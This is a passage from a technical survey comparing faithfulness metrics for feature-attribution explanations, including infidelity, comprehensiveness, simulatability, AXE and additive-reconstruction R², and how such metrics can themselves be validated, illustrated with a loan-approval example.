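The term φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. The sum is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the square bracket contains the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

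Take an approved applicant from the north, and write high income and a northern postcode as 1 and their opposites as 0. The evaluator switches one of the two features at random. Switching income lowers the output by 1, and switching postcode leaves it unchanged. Earlier, one version of SHAP gave this applicant's income and postcode 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gave them 0.5 and 0. Their infidelity is:

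- 0.3 and 0.2: ((0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.265
- 0.5 and 0: ((0.5 − 1)² + (0 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.125

Attributions of 1 and 0 would have an infidelity of zero, the best possible score. But the 0.5 is correct by SHAP's own standard, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average output, which is 0.5. The switch compares them with a low-income applicant, whose output is 0. Infidelity therefore penalises the explanation partly for using a different baseline.

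Faithfulness correlation is more forgiving about scale. The evaluator picks many random sets S of n features, replaces each set with fixed values, and computes the correlation between the total attribution of a set and the fall in output:

faithfulness correlation = Corr( Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x∖S) )

When one feature is replaced at a time, all three attributions for the northern applicant score a perfect 1, because each assigns more to income than to postcode. The sets of replaced features are much larger for images. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 random sets, each with about 5% of the image's values.

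Mollas and colleagues test only the sign of each attribution. Their truthfulness metric raises and lowers each feature a little and checks whether the prediction moves in the direction the attribution implies. The score is the share of features that pass both checks. The evaluator has to set the amount of noise used to change the features and a tolerance, 0.0001 by default, below which a change in the prediction is ignored. In one of their examples, a feature has a positive weight, and raising it lifts the prediction from 0.70 to 0.85, but lowering it has no effect, so the weight counts as untruthful. That seems harsh, because a model whose output is flat below the feature's current value and increases above that value would respond this way, and no single sign could describe its behavior.

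### When either of two reasons is enough

Suppose the lender changes its rule to approve anyone with a high income or high savings, and one applicant has both. Setting either feature to low leaves the approval in place because the other is enough. Someone who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

If "removing" a feature means setting income or savings to low, or switching the postcode, four possible explanations of this approval score as follows:

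| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | ERASER sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0 | 0 |
| savings | 0 | 0 |
| income and savings | 1 | 0 |
| postcode | 0 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness gives "income" the same score as "postcode", which the model never uses. ERASER sufficiency gives those two different scores, but it scores "income" the same as the fuller explanation that names both reasons. If the lender instead requires both a high income and high savings, removing income flips the decision, so "income" alone gets a perfect comprehensiveness of 1, even though savings mattered just as much. ERASER sufficiency reveals the omission, because a high income alone is no longer enough for approval, and this is a good reason to report the two measures together.

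Infidelity has the same difficulty with the either-or rule. If the evaluator changes only one feature at a time, the best attribution gives zero to both income and savings, for an infidelity of 0. Giving each 0.5 results in an infidelity of 0.25. If the evaluator also lowers both together a third of the time, the order reverses, with the zeros scoring 0.33 and the halves 0.17. No pair of numbers can then score 0, because each would have to be zero and their sum would have to be one. Wang and Wang similarly object that metrics that remove pixels in order of importance assume that features act separately, which is true only of additive models.

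Shanklin and colleagues use this kind of interaction to prove that leading metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their model has four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Removing the first two together lowers it by 14, but removing the last two together lowers it by 19. Infidelity, computed with single-feature changes, gives the highest rank to the attribution that lists the four individual decreases, whose top two features are the first and second. Comprehensiveness gives the highest rank to an explanation that names the third and fourth.

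Such disagreements also occur in practice. On a dataset of sentence pairs, DeYoung and colleagues chose words by their attention weights, which a network uses to combine the words of a text. These words scored better than randomly chosen ones on comprehensiveness (0.11 against 0.08) but worse on ERASER sufficiency, where lower is better (0.58 against 0.49).

### How much depends on the replacement

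Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the choice of replacement can determine which explainer scores best, even for a linear model. If the evaluator replaces features with zeros, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input are among the explainers with the best possible deletion score. If the evaluator adds random noise instead, plain gradients are among the best.

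Two ways of changing the input can rank the same features differently, and both rankings can be correct because they describe different changes. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero subtracts its weight times its value from the output, while adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 10. Setting each to zero in turn changes the output by 3 and 10, so the second seems more important. Adding 0.5 to each in turn changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first seems more important.

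Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using 11 pixel replacements that included zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion changed greatly with the replacement. The ranking by insertion was much steadier, but this is weak evidence that it was right, because insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and about 80% of its score came from images unlike the network's usual inputs.

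A replacement that looks empty to a person, such as a grey square, may still carry information for a network. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images consisting only of the replacement, it still confidently predicted a class for most of them. Filling the gap with realistic scenery can also fail. They consider a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the evaluator deletes the snow, an image generator fills the space with more snow, and the prediction stays the same even though the explanation correctly identified the snow. They propose computing a separate blank image for each network, one that leaves the network's last internal layer at zero.

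An evaluator can at least avoid replacing pixels in a way that favours one explainer. Integrated Gradients often measures contributions relative to a black image, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* replaces pixels with the average colour of the training images instead of black.

The results also depend on how many features are altered. Wang and Wang compared random pixels with those chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image using one of the network's later layers. When they masked a small share of the image, the random pixels lowered the network's score faster, but this advantage faded as the share grew. They attribute the advantage partly to scattered pixels disrupting an image more than a solid patch does. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps from the same explainer did better on deletion, while coarser, more spread-out ones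 did better on insertion.

The test can also fail to identify a correct explanation if the change to the input is too small. Rawal and colleagues describe a model that uses only the first of two features. PGI scores the correct explanation above the wrong one only when the noise is large. Similarly, if a lender's threshold is £30,000 and an applicant earns £50,000, noise of a few hundred pounds would never change the decision, so "income" and "postcode" would both score zero. Larger noise would separate their scores, but it would also produce less realistic records.

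### Inserting a word to test a written explanation

Removing the features an explanation names is hard when the explanation is a paragraph of free text. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) introduced a test that instead adds something to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. As described in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), the evaluator inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the inserted word must have mattered, so the new explanation should mention it. The unfaithfulness score is the share of changed answers whose explanations don't mention the inserted word.

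In one example, a language model is given the statement that four horses are pulling a carriage and has to determine whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. Its explanation is that they could be scrawny or not. When the evaluator inserts the word "joyous" before "horses", the probabilities of the answers shift sharply, and the model's new explanation is that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny. This explanation passes the test even though its reasoning is odd.

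Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation, since the inserted word would always be there. They also object to counting only changed answers. A shift from 49% to 51% can change the answer, while a shift from 1% to 49% may not, although it is far larger. Their alternative measures the total shift in the probabilities, where P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the insertion:

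shift = ½ Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the whole input in the explanation no longer helps, because a good score requires leaving out words that made little difference.

The two scores led to very different assessments of Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023. On commonsense questions, its explanations omitted the decisive word in only 24% of cases, the best result on any of three datasets. But the correlation was only 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the question and mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones. On sentence pairs like the one about the horses, the explanations omitted the decisive word in 29% of cases, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

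Even the improved test covers only a small part of an explanation's content. It concerns single inserted words, not the reasons for the original answer. It also looks for the exact word, so an explanation that uses a synonym fails, and it ignores claims in the explanation about that word. A model that changed its answer because of "joyous" and then wrote that it was irrelevant whether the horses were joyous would still get credit for mentioning the word.

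## The view that a good explanation lets one predict the model

An explanation that mentions "joyous" but says it didn't matter passes the inserted-word test, yet a reader who believed it would wrongly expect the same answer without the word. A more demanding test is to have a reader use the explanation to predict the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that a description of how features drive a model's predictions is a falsifiable claim, because a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's output. If the claim is true, someone who has read it should predict that output better than someone who hasn't.

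A predictive metric measures how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's decisions, usually on cases other than the one explained. New cases matter because an explanation such as "approved because approved" reveals the decision it accompanies but doesn't help the reader predict the decision for another applicant.

### People and student models

Simulatability is the degree to which explanations help a reader predict a model's outputs. Early studies tested this with people (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*), but such studies are expensive, and people learn little about a model from a few dozen examples. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) showed 30 crowdworkers a classifier's outputs on 40 film reviews, with supposedly important words highlighted, and asked them to predict its outputs on 20 more.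 The classifier labels 93.5% of reviews correctly, so workers could have scored well by judging the reviews themselves. To prevent this, the researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

Workers guessed correctly 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after seeing highlights based on attention weights, and 75% after seeing random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. An earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, in which people learned from 16 or 32 examples, also found no significant differences between explainers.

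For their main experiments, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the people with a second model, the student, which learns to imitate the first, the teacher. One student trains on inputs and the teacher's predictions. Another also receives explanations, for example through a penalty for paying attention to words that the explanation does not highlight. Each student's score is how often it agrees with the teacher on new inputs:

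simulation accuracy = Pr( student(x) = teacher(x) )

The explanations' value is the score of the student trained with them minus the score of the student trained without them. Neither student sees explanations during the test. If they did, an explainer could highlight the first few words of every review the teacher classified as positive and the next few words of every review it classified as negative, and the student could learn to predict the teacher from the highlight's position alone. On film reviews, highlights based on attention weights helped most, followed by Integrated Gradients, and LIME and plain gradients helped least.

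### How much the student contributes

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states this method's assumption that a student trained with good explanations will imitate the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none. But the size of the improvement also depends on the student. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an average rank of 9.5 out of ten when the student was BERT-base, a medium-sized language model, but 2.0 when it was BERT-large, a bigger version trained in the same way. Across all pairs of students and training methods, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

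A capable student with plenty of data can also learn to predict the teacher's behaviour without explanations. When Pruthi and colleagues tested explanations from a question-answering model, they raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000, and not at all with 16,000. The explanations were no worse with 16,000 examples, but the student could learn enough from the examples alone. Researchers can limit the student's size or data to keep the gain visible, but the score then depends on the limits they chose.

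Explanations can even help a student without containing any information about the teacher. One student, a BiLSTM (an older and smaller kind of text network), learned to predict the highlighted words as a second task. With 4,000 examples, it agreed with the teacher on 71.1% of reviews without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, and 77.4% with highlights that followed the trivial code. The other students generally gained little or nothing from the code, so the extra task itself may have helped the BiLSTM learn.

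### Language models as readers

Language models can read explanations in any form and need no training for the test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five of them to predict the behaviour of 18 others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The readers then predicted its answer for a real patient whose record differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

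normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.3. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. However, for between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five readers made a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

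Most of these gains came from reading any competent account of why someone might give the answer, rather than from information about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 0.359 to 0.317 for the GPT-5 family, and from 0.350 to 0.332 for Gemma 3. They attribute the difference to models' knowledge of themselves.

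*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for questions about Wikipedia passages. The step-by-step reasoning that Llama 3 8B wrote before answering one question made a reader 24.0 percentage points better at predicting its answer to another question on the same passage. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the reader correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer. This fact about the passage would help to predict the answer of any model that reads carefully.

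A reader may also ignore the explanation and simply do the task. Poché and colleagues gave language models only a task description and the class names, and asked them to predict another model's classifications. The other model was wrong on half of the chosen cases, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. For one classifier of professional biographies, an explainer that associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" did no better than one that offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty".

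Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops readers from solving the task directly. But when Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that revealed only that Class_0 was "surgeon", it outscored every other concept-based explanation they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Their readers were fairly small language models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

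### AXE and its three principles

Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, replaces the student with a simple procedure that looks up similar cases. They designed it around three principles for judging feature attributions:

- **Local contextualisation:** a metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the case changes.
- **Model relativism:** a metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
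- **On-manifold evaluation:** an explanation's score should not change if the model changes only on off-data inputs, which are artificial inputs unlike those it meets in use.

Rawal and colleagues direct the first two principles at benchmarks that use a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every case. Their example is a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Several common agreement scores check only the order and signs of the attributions, so they give full marks to any explanation with two positive numbers, the first larger. The same explanations would get full marks if the model's weights were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first. The complaint about using the same weights for every case is weaker, because a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere. It applies to explanations that, like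 SHAP, measure how much a feature contributed in a particular case.

The third principle rules out the prediction-gap metrics, PGI and PGU, which run the model on altered records. AXE uses only recorded cases and the model's predictions for them:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for a case, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k recorded cases nearest to it, comparing them on those features alone.
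3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case, using the features that each case's own explanation ranks highest.
5. Report the share of the model's outputs predicted correctly.

For the lender, let n be 1 and k be large. Explanation A names income, so an approved applicant's neighbours also have high incomes. The model approved all of them, so AXE correctly predicts approval. It predicts refusals correctly in the same way, so A scores 1.0. Explanation B names postcode. A northerner's neighbours are other northerners, 90% of whom the model approved, so AXE predicts approval for all northerners and refusal for all southerners. That is correct for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so B scores 0.9, even though the model never uses postcode. With a single neighbour chosen at random from those with the same postcode, B would score about 0.82,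 the same as its consistency, because the neighbour takes the place of the random guesser.

For the diabetic patient whose four charts differed, AXE with n = 4 and k = 5 gives SHAP a score of 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. These look like the shares of the five neighbours that the network also classed as diabetic. If so, SHAP leads Integrated Gradients by only one neighbour. AXE also ignores signs, so it cannot show whether the patient's BMI was evidence for or against diabetes, which was the most striking difference between the charts.

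The choice of n also matters because a correct ranking and a wrong one may have the same top four features. Rawal and colleagues therefore suggest computing the score for every n and combining the results, so that the order of all the features counts. The published algorithm also leaves open whether a case can be its own neighbour. If it can, and no two cases share the same feature values, every explanation gets a perfect score when k is 1.

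### Choosing between similar models

In a follow-up from January 2026, Rawal and colleagues apply the principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. A lender with several equally accurate models might use explanations to find out which rely on an applicant's sex. For this purpose, an evaluation should favour different explanations for models that work differently. Fixed-reference scores can fail to do this. If one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3, the agreement scores give the same explanation a perfect score for both, although the relative importance of the features differs.

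AXE compares each explanation with a model's predictions, so it can distinguish two models where their predictions differ. If they make the same predictions on every recorded case, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both. Rawal and colleagues want this result when the models work in the same way on real cases and differ only on off-data inputs. But the scores would also be the same if two lenders' models made the same prediction for every applicant, one using income and the other postcode. AXE therefore satisfies model relativism only to the extent that the models' recorded predictions differ. The follow-up contains no new experiment on this point and repeats the results of the 2025 fairwashing test, in which AXE scored the correct explanations highest.

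### Adding up the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer criticise student models because a stronger student extracts more from the same explanation and can learn things that are not in the explanation. Their alternative just adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature. Unlike AXE, it uses the size and sign of every effect.

The method starts with a curve for each feature. Two of the explainers Selbæk and Hammer tested already produce curves. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows, for each value of a feature, what the model's average prediction would be if every case had that value and kept its other features. Accumulated local effects (ALE) divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, measures how the prediction changes across each interval for the cases already in it, and adds up the changes. SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer group the training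 cases into 20 bins by the value of a feature and average its attributions within each bin. For LIME, they first convert each slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the curves, each shifted to average zero. The prediction for a new case x is

g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

The level a makes the average of g match the model's average prediction, and nothing else is fitted. The score compares g with the model f on cases that the explainer has not seen:

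R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average f)²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

For the lender, PDP gives +0.5 for a high income, −0.5 for a low one, and zero for either postcode. Adding these to the level of 0.5 reproduces every decision, so R² is 1. The version of SHAP that gave an approved northerner 0.3 for income and 0.2 for postcode does slightly worse. It gives approved southerners 0.7 for income, so a high income gets 0.34 on average, while a northern postcode always gets 0.2 and a southern one −0.2. Adding these averages to 0.5 gives 1.04 for an approved northerner but only 0.64 for an approved southerner. The errors for refused applicants are similar, and R² is 0.94.

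The made-up explainer that assigned 0.5 to postcode for every approval and −0.5 for every refusal had perfect consistency. Here its curve gives northerners 0.4 on average, so it predicts 0.9 for everyone in the north and 0.1 for everyone in the south, and R² drops to 0.64. Selbæk and Hammer warn that this advantage disappears if the reader averages the total SHAP values of nearby cases, because each total is the model's prediction minus a constant, and made-up attributions with the same totals would score equally well.

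### Results on 13 datasets

Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets with four types of model, including neural networks and random forests. They also damaged the explanations by shuffling each curve's values, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values. In a third version, they rescaled each curve to fit the model's predictions as well as possible.

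| Explainer | R² | R² after shuffling | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| No explanation | – | – | 0.781 |

Shuffling made every explainer worse than guessing the average, so the score depends on what the curves contain. The gap between ALE and PDP was too small to be statistically significant. LIME scored low largely because its fitting procedure shrinks the slopes. Rescaling reduced the distance between LIME and SHAP from 0.26 to 0.06.

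The last row is a control for the step that turns attributions into curves. Selbæk and Hammer put the model's own predictions through the same binning, without an explainer, and rescaled the results. The control scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and PDP, although the difference from ALE was not significant at the usual threshold. They claim that the control scores below every explanation method, but their comparison leaves out LIME, whose rescaled score of 0.762 is lower. This simple method of plotting the model's average prediction against each feature still comes within about 0.04 of SHAP.

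### Why the ranking changes

SHAP's lead depends on the data. It scored lower than PDP on all five artificial datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are usually related.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of a model's PDP curves has the smallest squared error of any additive summary of the model. Suppose a PDP sets everyone's income to £30,000. If income is independent of the other features, the average prediction equals the average for people who actually earn £30,000, and no other curve for income alone could have a smaller squared error. The curves for different features also don't overlap, so adding them doesn't count any effect twice. Any remaining error comes from interactions, which no sum of single-feature curves can capture.

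When features are related, the two averages can differ, because PDP includes combinations that rarely occur, and the curves may overlap. Rescaling helps in these cases. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, it raised PDP's R² by 59% for neural networks and 4% for random forests. With independent features, it barely changed R² for neural networks and slightly lowered it for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that neural networks extrapolate more erratically than random forests to unusual combinations, but they did not test this.

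SHAP doesn't always outperform PDP when features are related, though. The lender's applicants have closely related incomes and postcodes, yet PDP reconstructs the model perfectly because the model doesn't combine the two. The average results also leave out one dataset on which PDP failed so badly for one type of model that that result would have dominated the comparison.

### Interactions and understanding

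If the reader is additive, an explanation gets no credit for describing an interaction. Take the earlier model that outputs 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise, and suppose all four combinations of signs are equally common. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so both PDP curves are flat and R² is 0. A person could predict every case from the sentence "the output is 1 when the signs match", but that rule cannot be written as a sum of two curves. AXE can handle this example if n is 2, because a case's nearest neighbours on both features will mostly have the same signs as the case.

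Selbæk and Hammer respond by also reporting the R² of the summed PDP curves as a reference. If it is low, the model may have too many interactions for any additive explanation to do well. But this R² is an upper limit on an additive explanation's score only when features are independent, and on the real datasets 48% of the other explainers' scores exceeded it. Adding curves for pairs of features would capture some interactions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and choosing among them would bring back the fitting that the method was meant to avoid.

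An explanation can also contain information that no person could use. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explainer could spread its content over forty features and still score well. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a complete list of the teacher's weights would allow perfect imitation, so they admit only formats that people can follow, such as highlighted words.

A more readable explanation does not necessarily improve predictions more. Hong and Roth improved a reader's predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, by presenting the sentence that an attribution method had ranked highest in a fixed template. When another language model rewrote the attribution results as more fluent prose, predictions improved by only about 2 points. The gains also depended on the reader, since a language-model reader's gains from the template explanations correlated weakly or negatively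 with those of a trained student.

One way to deal with this dependence is to specify the reader in the claim. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model, and it tests both. On this view, a high score for SHAP from an additive reader is good evidence that SHAP helps an analyst who adds up the curves to predict the model, but weaker evidence that it helps a loan officer who looks only at the longest bar on the chart.

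## The view that a metric must first pass tests with known answers

A sensible definition is not enough to justify a metric. Agreement with the model, response to changed inputs and help in predicting the model are all sensible things to ask of an explanation, but scores built on them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Another view treats metrics as measuring instruments. Just as people test new scales with known weights, an evaluator can test a metric on cases where the correct explanation, or the correct ranking of several explanations, is known. If the metric gets these right, the evaluator has some reason to use it where the answer is unknown. Selbæk and Hammer observe that researchers rarely do this and usually defend a metric by arguing that its definition is reasonable.

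### Two tests that need no correct explanation

Known weights are hard to find, a difficulty that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call the challenge of unverifiability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Since nobody can verify a neural network's explanations, nobody can verify the scores that a metric gives them either. They conclude that, without correct explanations, an evaluator cannot establish a metric's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). The evaluator can still test its reliability (how consistently it behaves).

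Their software, MetaQuantus, makes two kinds of change to an image or to the network's weights. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, and a disruptive change alters it. For example, adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel is minor, while adding noise of up to 1 is disruptive. After each change, the explainer produces a new explanation and the metric scores it. MetaQuantus then averages four results, each between 0 and 1:

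- how similar the metric's scores are before and after a minor change
- how often explainers keep their rank after a minor change
- how different the scores are before and after a disruptive change
- how often the score gets worse after a disruptive change

None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, scored close to 1. Their averages ranged from 0.480 for faithfulness correlation to 0.698 for pixel-flipping, a metric similar to deletion that alters pixels in order of importance. Under faithfulness correlation, explainers kept their rank after a minor change only about a third of the time, which is what shuffling the ranks of the experiment's three explainers at random would produce.

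Other metrics were stable because they hardly responded to anything. The complexity metric, which measures how widely an explanation spreads importance across pixels, kept every rank after minor changes. But its score got worse in only 23% of cases after disruptive changes to the image, and in 12% after disruptive changes to the network. The pointing game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object in the photograph, reacted to a disrupted network in only 3% of cases. Hedström and colleagues suspect that almost any explanation passes this check when the object fills much of the picture.

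A faithfulness metric should not necessarily fail the second kind of test because its scores stay high. A network with scrambled weights still computes something, and a good explainer would describe that computation accurately. The explanation would then deserve a high score, but MetaQuantus would count that score against the metric. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that reliability does not imply validity. A metric can be consistently wrong, like scales that always read two kilos too heavy.

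### Models simple enough to read

A transparent model can supply the missing answers. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number that depended on how many of each shape there were. A tree reaches its prediction by checking one pixel after another, so its path shows which pixels it used. The researchers treated these pixels, weighted by how useful each check had been in training, as a perfect explanation. They then computed four metrics on 2,000 further images, first with a black background and then with photographs of textures behind the shapes.

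| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Faithfulness estimate resembles faithfulness correlation but alters one region at a time. Region perturbation alters regions in order of importance and averages the fall in the model's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that none of the four metrics was reliable enough for real use.

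Some of these low scores may result from a flawed answer key. The path shows which pixels the tree checked, but the weights describe how useful those checks were across the training images, not how much they affected this prediction. Infidelity can reach 0 only if the weights predict the exact changes in output, which these weights were not designed to do. Region perturbation averages a fall in output, so even a perfect explanation would score 1 only if the model's outputs happened to be the right size. The difference between the two backgrounds is stronger evidence against the metrics, because the same procedure produced the explanations both times, yet faithfulness correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.30. The researchers attribute the drop to the textured background, which they say makes the altered images look less like the training images.

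Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, used an answer key that fits the explanations better. Their models are sums of separate parts, for example:

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂, x₃)

The value of each part is its exact contribution to the prediction. An explainer such as SHAP returns one number per feature, so Carmichael and Scheirer compared its number for the first feature with f₁ and the sum of its other two numbers with f₂. They ran five explainers on thousands of artificial models and on several real tasks. SHAP did best, but every explainer got worse as the models gained features and interactions. Some explanations matched the model's output accurately but divided the credit wrongly among the features, so a metric that checked only the total would have passed them.

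Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct answer differently again in their later synthetic framework. They measure the importance of each part of the input by how much the model's output falls when they remove that part. The image training data also includes examples with parts already missing, such as silhouettes of birds without wings, so that inputs with parts removed resemble what the model was trained on. For tables of numbers, they lower each feature by one step on a scale of 100 and record the change in output. They used these answers to score nine explainers, but the same answers could also be used to check metrics.

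On the table data, gradients matched the correct importances almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. On the bird silhouettes, no explainer scored above 0.38. Gradients succeed on the table data almost by definition, because the correct importances are found by lowering a feature by one small step and recording the change, which is nearly the same as measuring the slope. Integrated Gradients and SHAP lose points because they compare the input with a distant baseline instead. Carmichael and Scheirer's correct answers would favour these two methods. They criticise an earlier benchmark for using slopes as the correct answer, because a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution.

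The correct answer for a transparent model is known only after someone has decided what "importance" means. Metrics disagree partly because their designers defined it differently, and anyone who designs a test on a transparent model also has to choose a definition.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer avoid this decision by using a known ranking in place of a known explanation. A reasonable explanation should be better than a copy of it with random errors added, however "importance" is defined.

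They applied this to their own metric, which rebuilds the model's predictions from an explanation, and to five others. Each explanation again consisted of one curve per feature. They made three noisy copies of every explanation, with noise 0.5, 1 and 2 times as large as the curve's variation. In a fourth copy, they shuffled each curve's values, as they had when checking their own metric. They damaged the explanations rather than the data because noisy data would also change the correct explanation, making the right ranking uncertain.

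The table gives the share of cases in which each metric scored the original above the damaged copy, averaged over 13 real datasets. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Metric | Shuffled | Noise 2 | Noise 1 | Noise 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.932 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
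| Infidelity | 0.347 | 0.962 | 0.887 | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.291 | 0.364 | 0.361 | 0.368 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.283 | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.324 |

The difference between the top two is not statistically significant, and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim their metric is better than faithfulness correlation. Infidelity detected heavy noise well but usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects, and infidelity, which makes small changes to the input, mostly tests sizes.

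Sparseness and complexity did worse than guessing at every level of damage. Both reward explanations that concentrate on a few features. Random noise tends to inflate some features more than others, so the damaged explanation looks more concentrated. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks report them next to metrics that are, so a reader could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

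Max-sensitivity's high average is less impressive than it looks. Its results are almost the same for mild noise, heavy noise and shuffling, probably because all three make smooth curves jagged, so similar inputs get different explanations. An explanation can also be smooth and false, like the one that names postcode for every applicant, but no copy in this experiment contained that kind of error.

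The ranking is also certain only if the original explanation is reasonably good. Selbæk and Hammer found an exception while developing their code. The LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs, and choosing the obvious one reverses the sign of every effect. If the model is a simple sum of effects, an explanation with every sign reversed has an R² of −3, because each error is twice the true deviation from the average, and its square is four times as large as the squared deviation. Shuffling the effects would raise R² to about −1, because they would no longer all have the wrong sign. A metric that scored the shuffled copy higher would be right. Selbæk and Hammer fixed the problem and added an automatic check for it.

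They also acknowledge that the test may favour some metrics, because it damages the curves and three of the six metrics use attributions calculated from those curves. Damaging the original attributions before turning them into curves might change the metrics' ranking.

### Metrics that pass and still disagree

People seldom need a metric to tell an explanation from a ruined copy of it. They usually want to choose between explainers, such as SHAP and LIME. Selbæk and Hammer therefore had each metric rank four explainers on the same model and data, and computed the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by R². Averaged over 1,040 comparisons, the correlations were:

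- faithfulness correlation: 0.45
- infidelity: 0.43
- max-sensitivity: 0.04
- sparseness: 0.01
- complexity: 0.00

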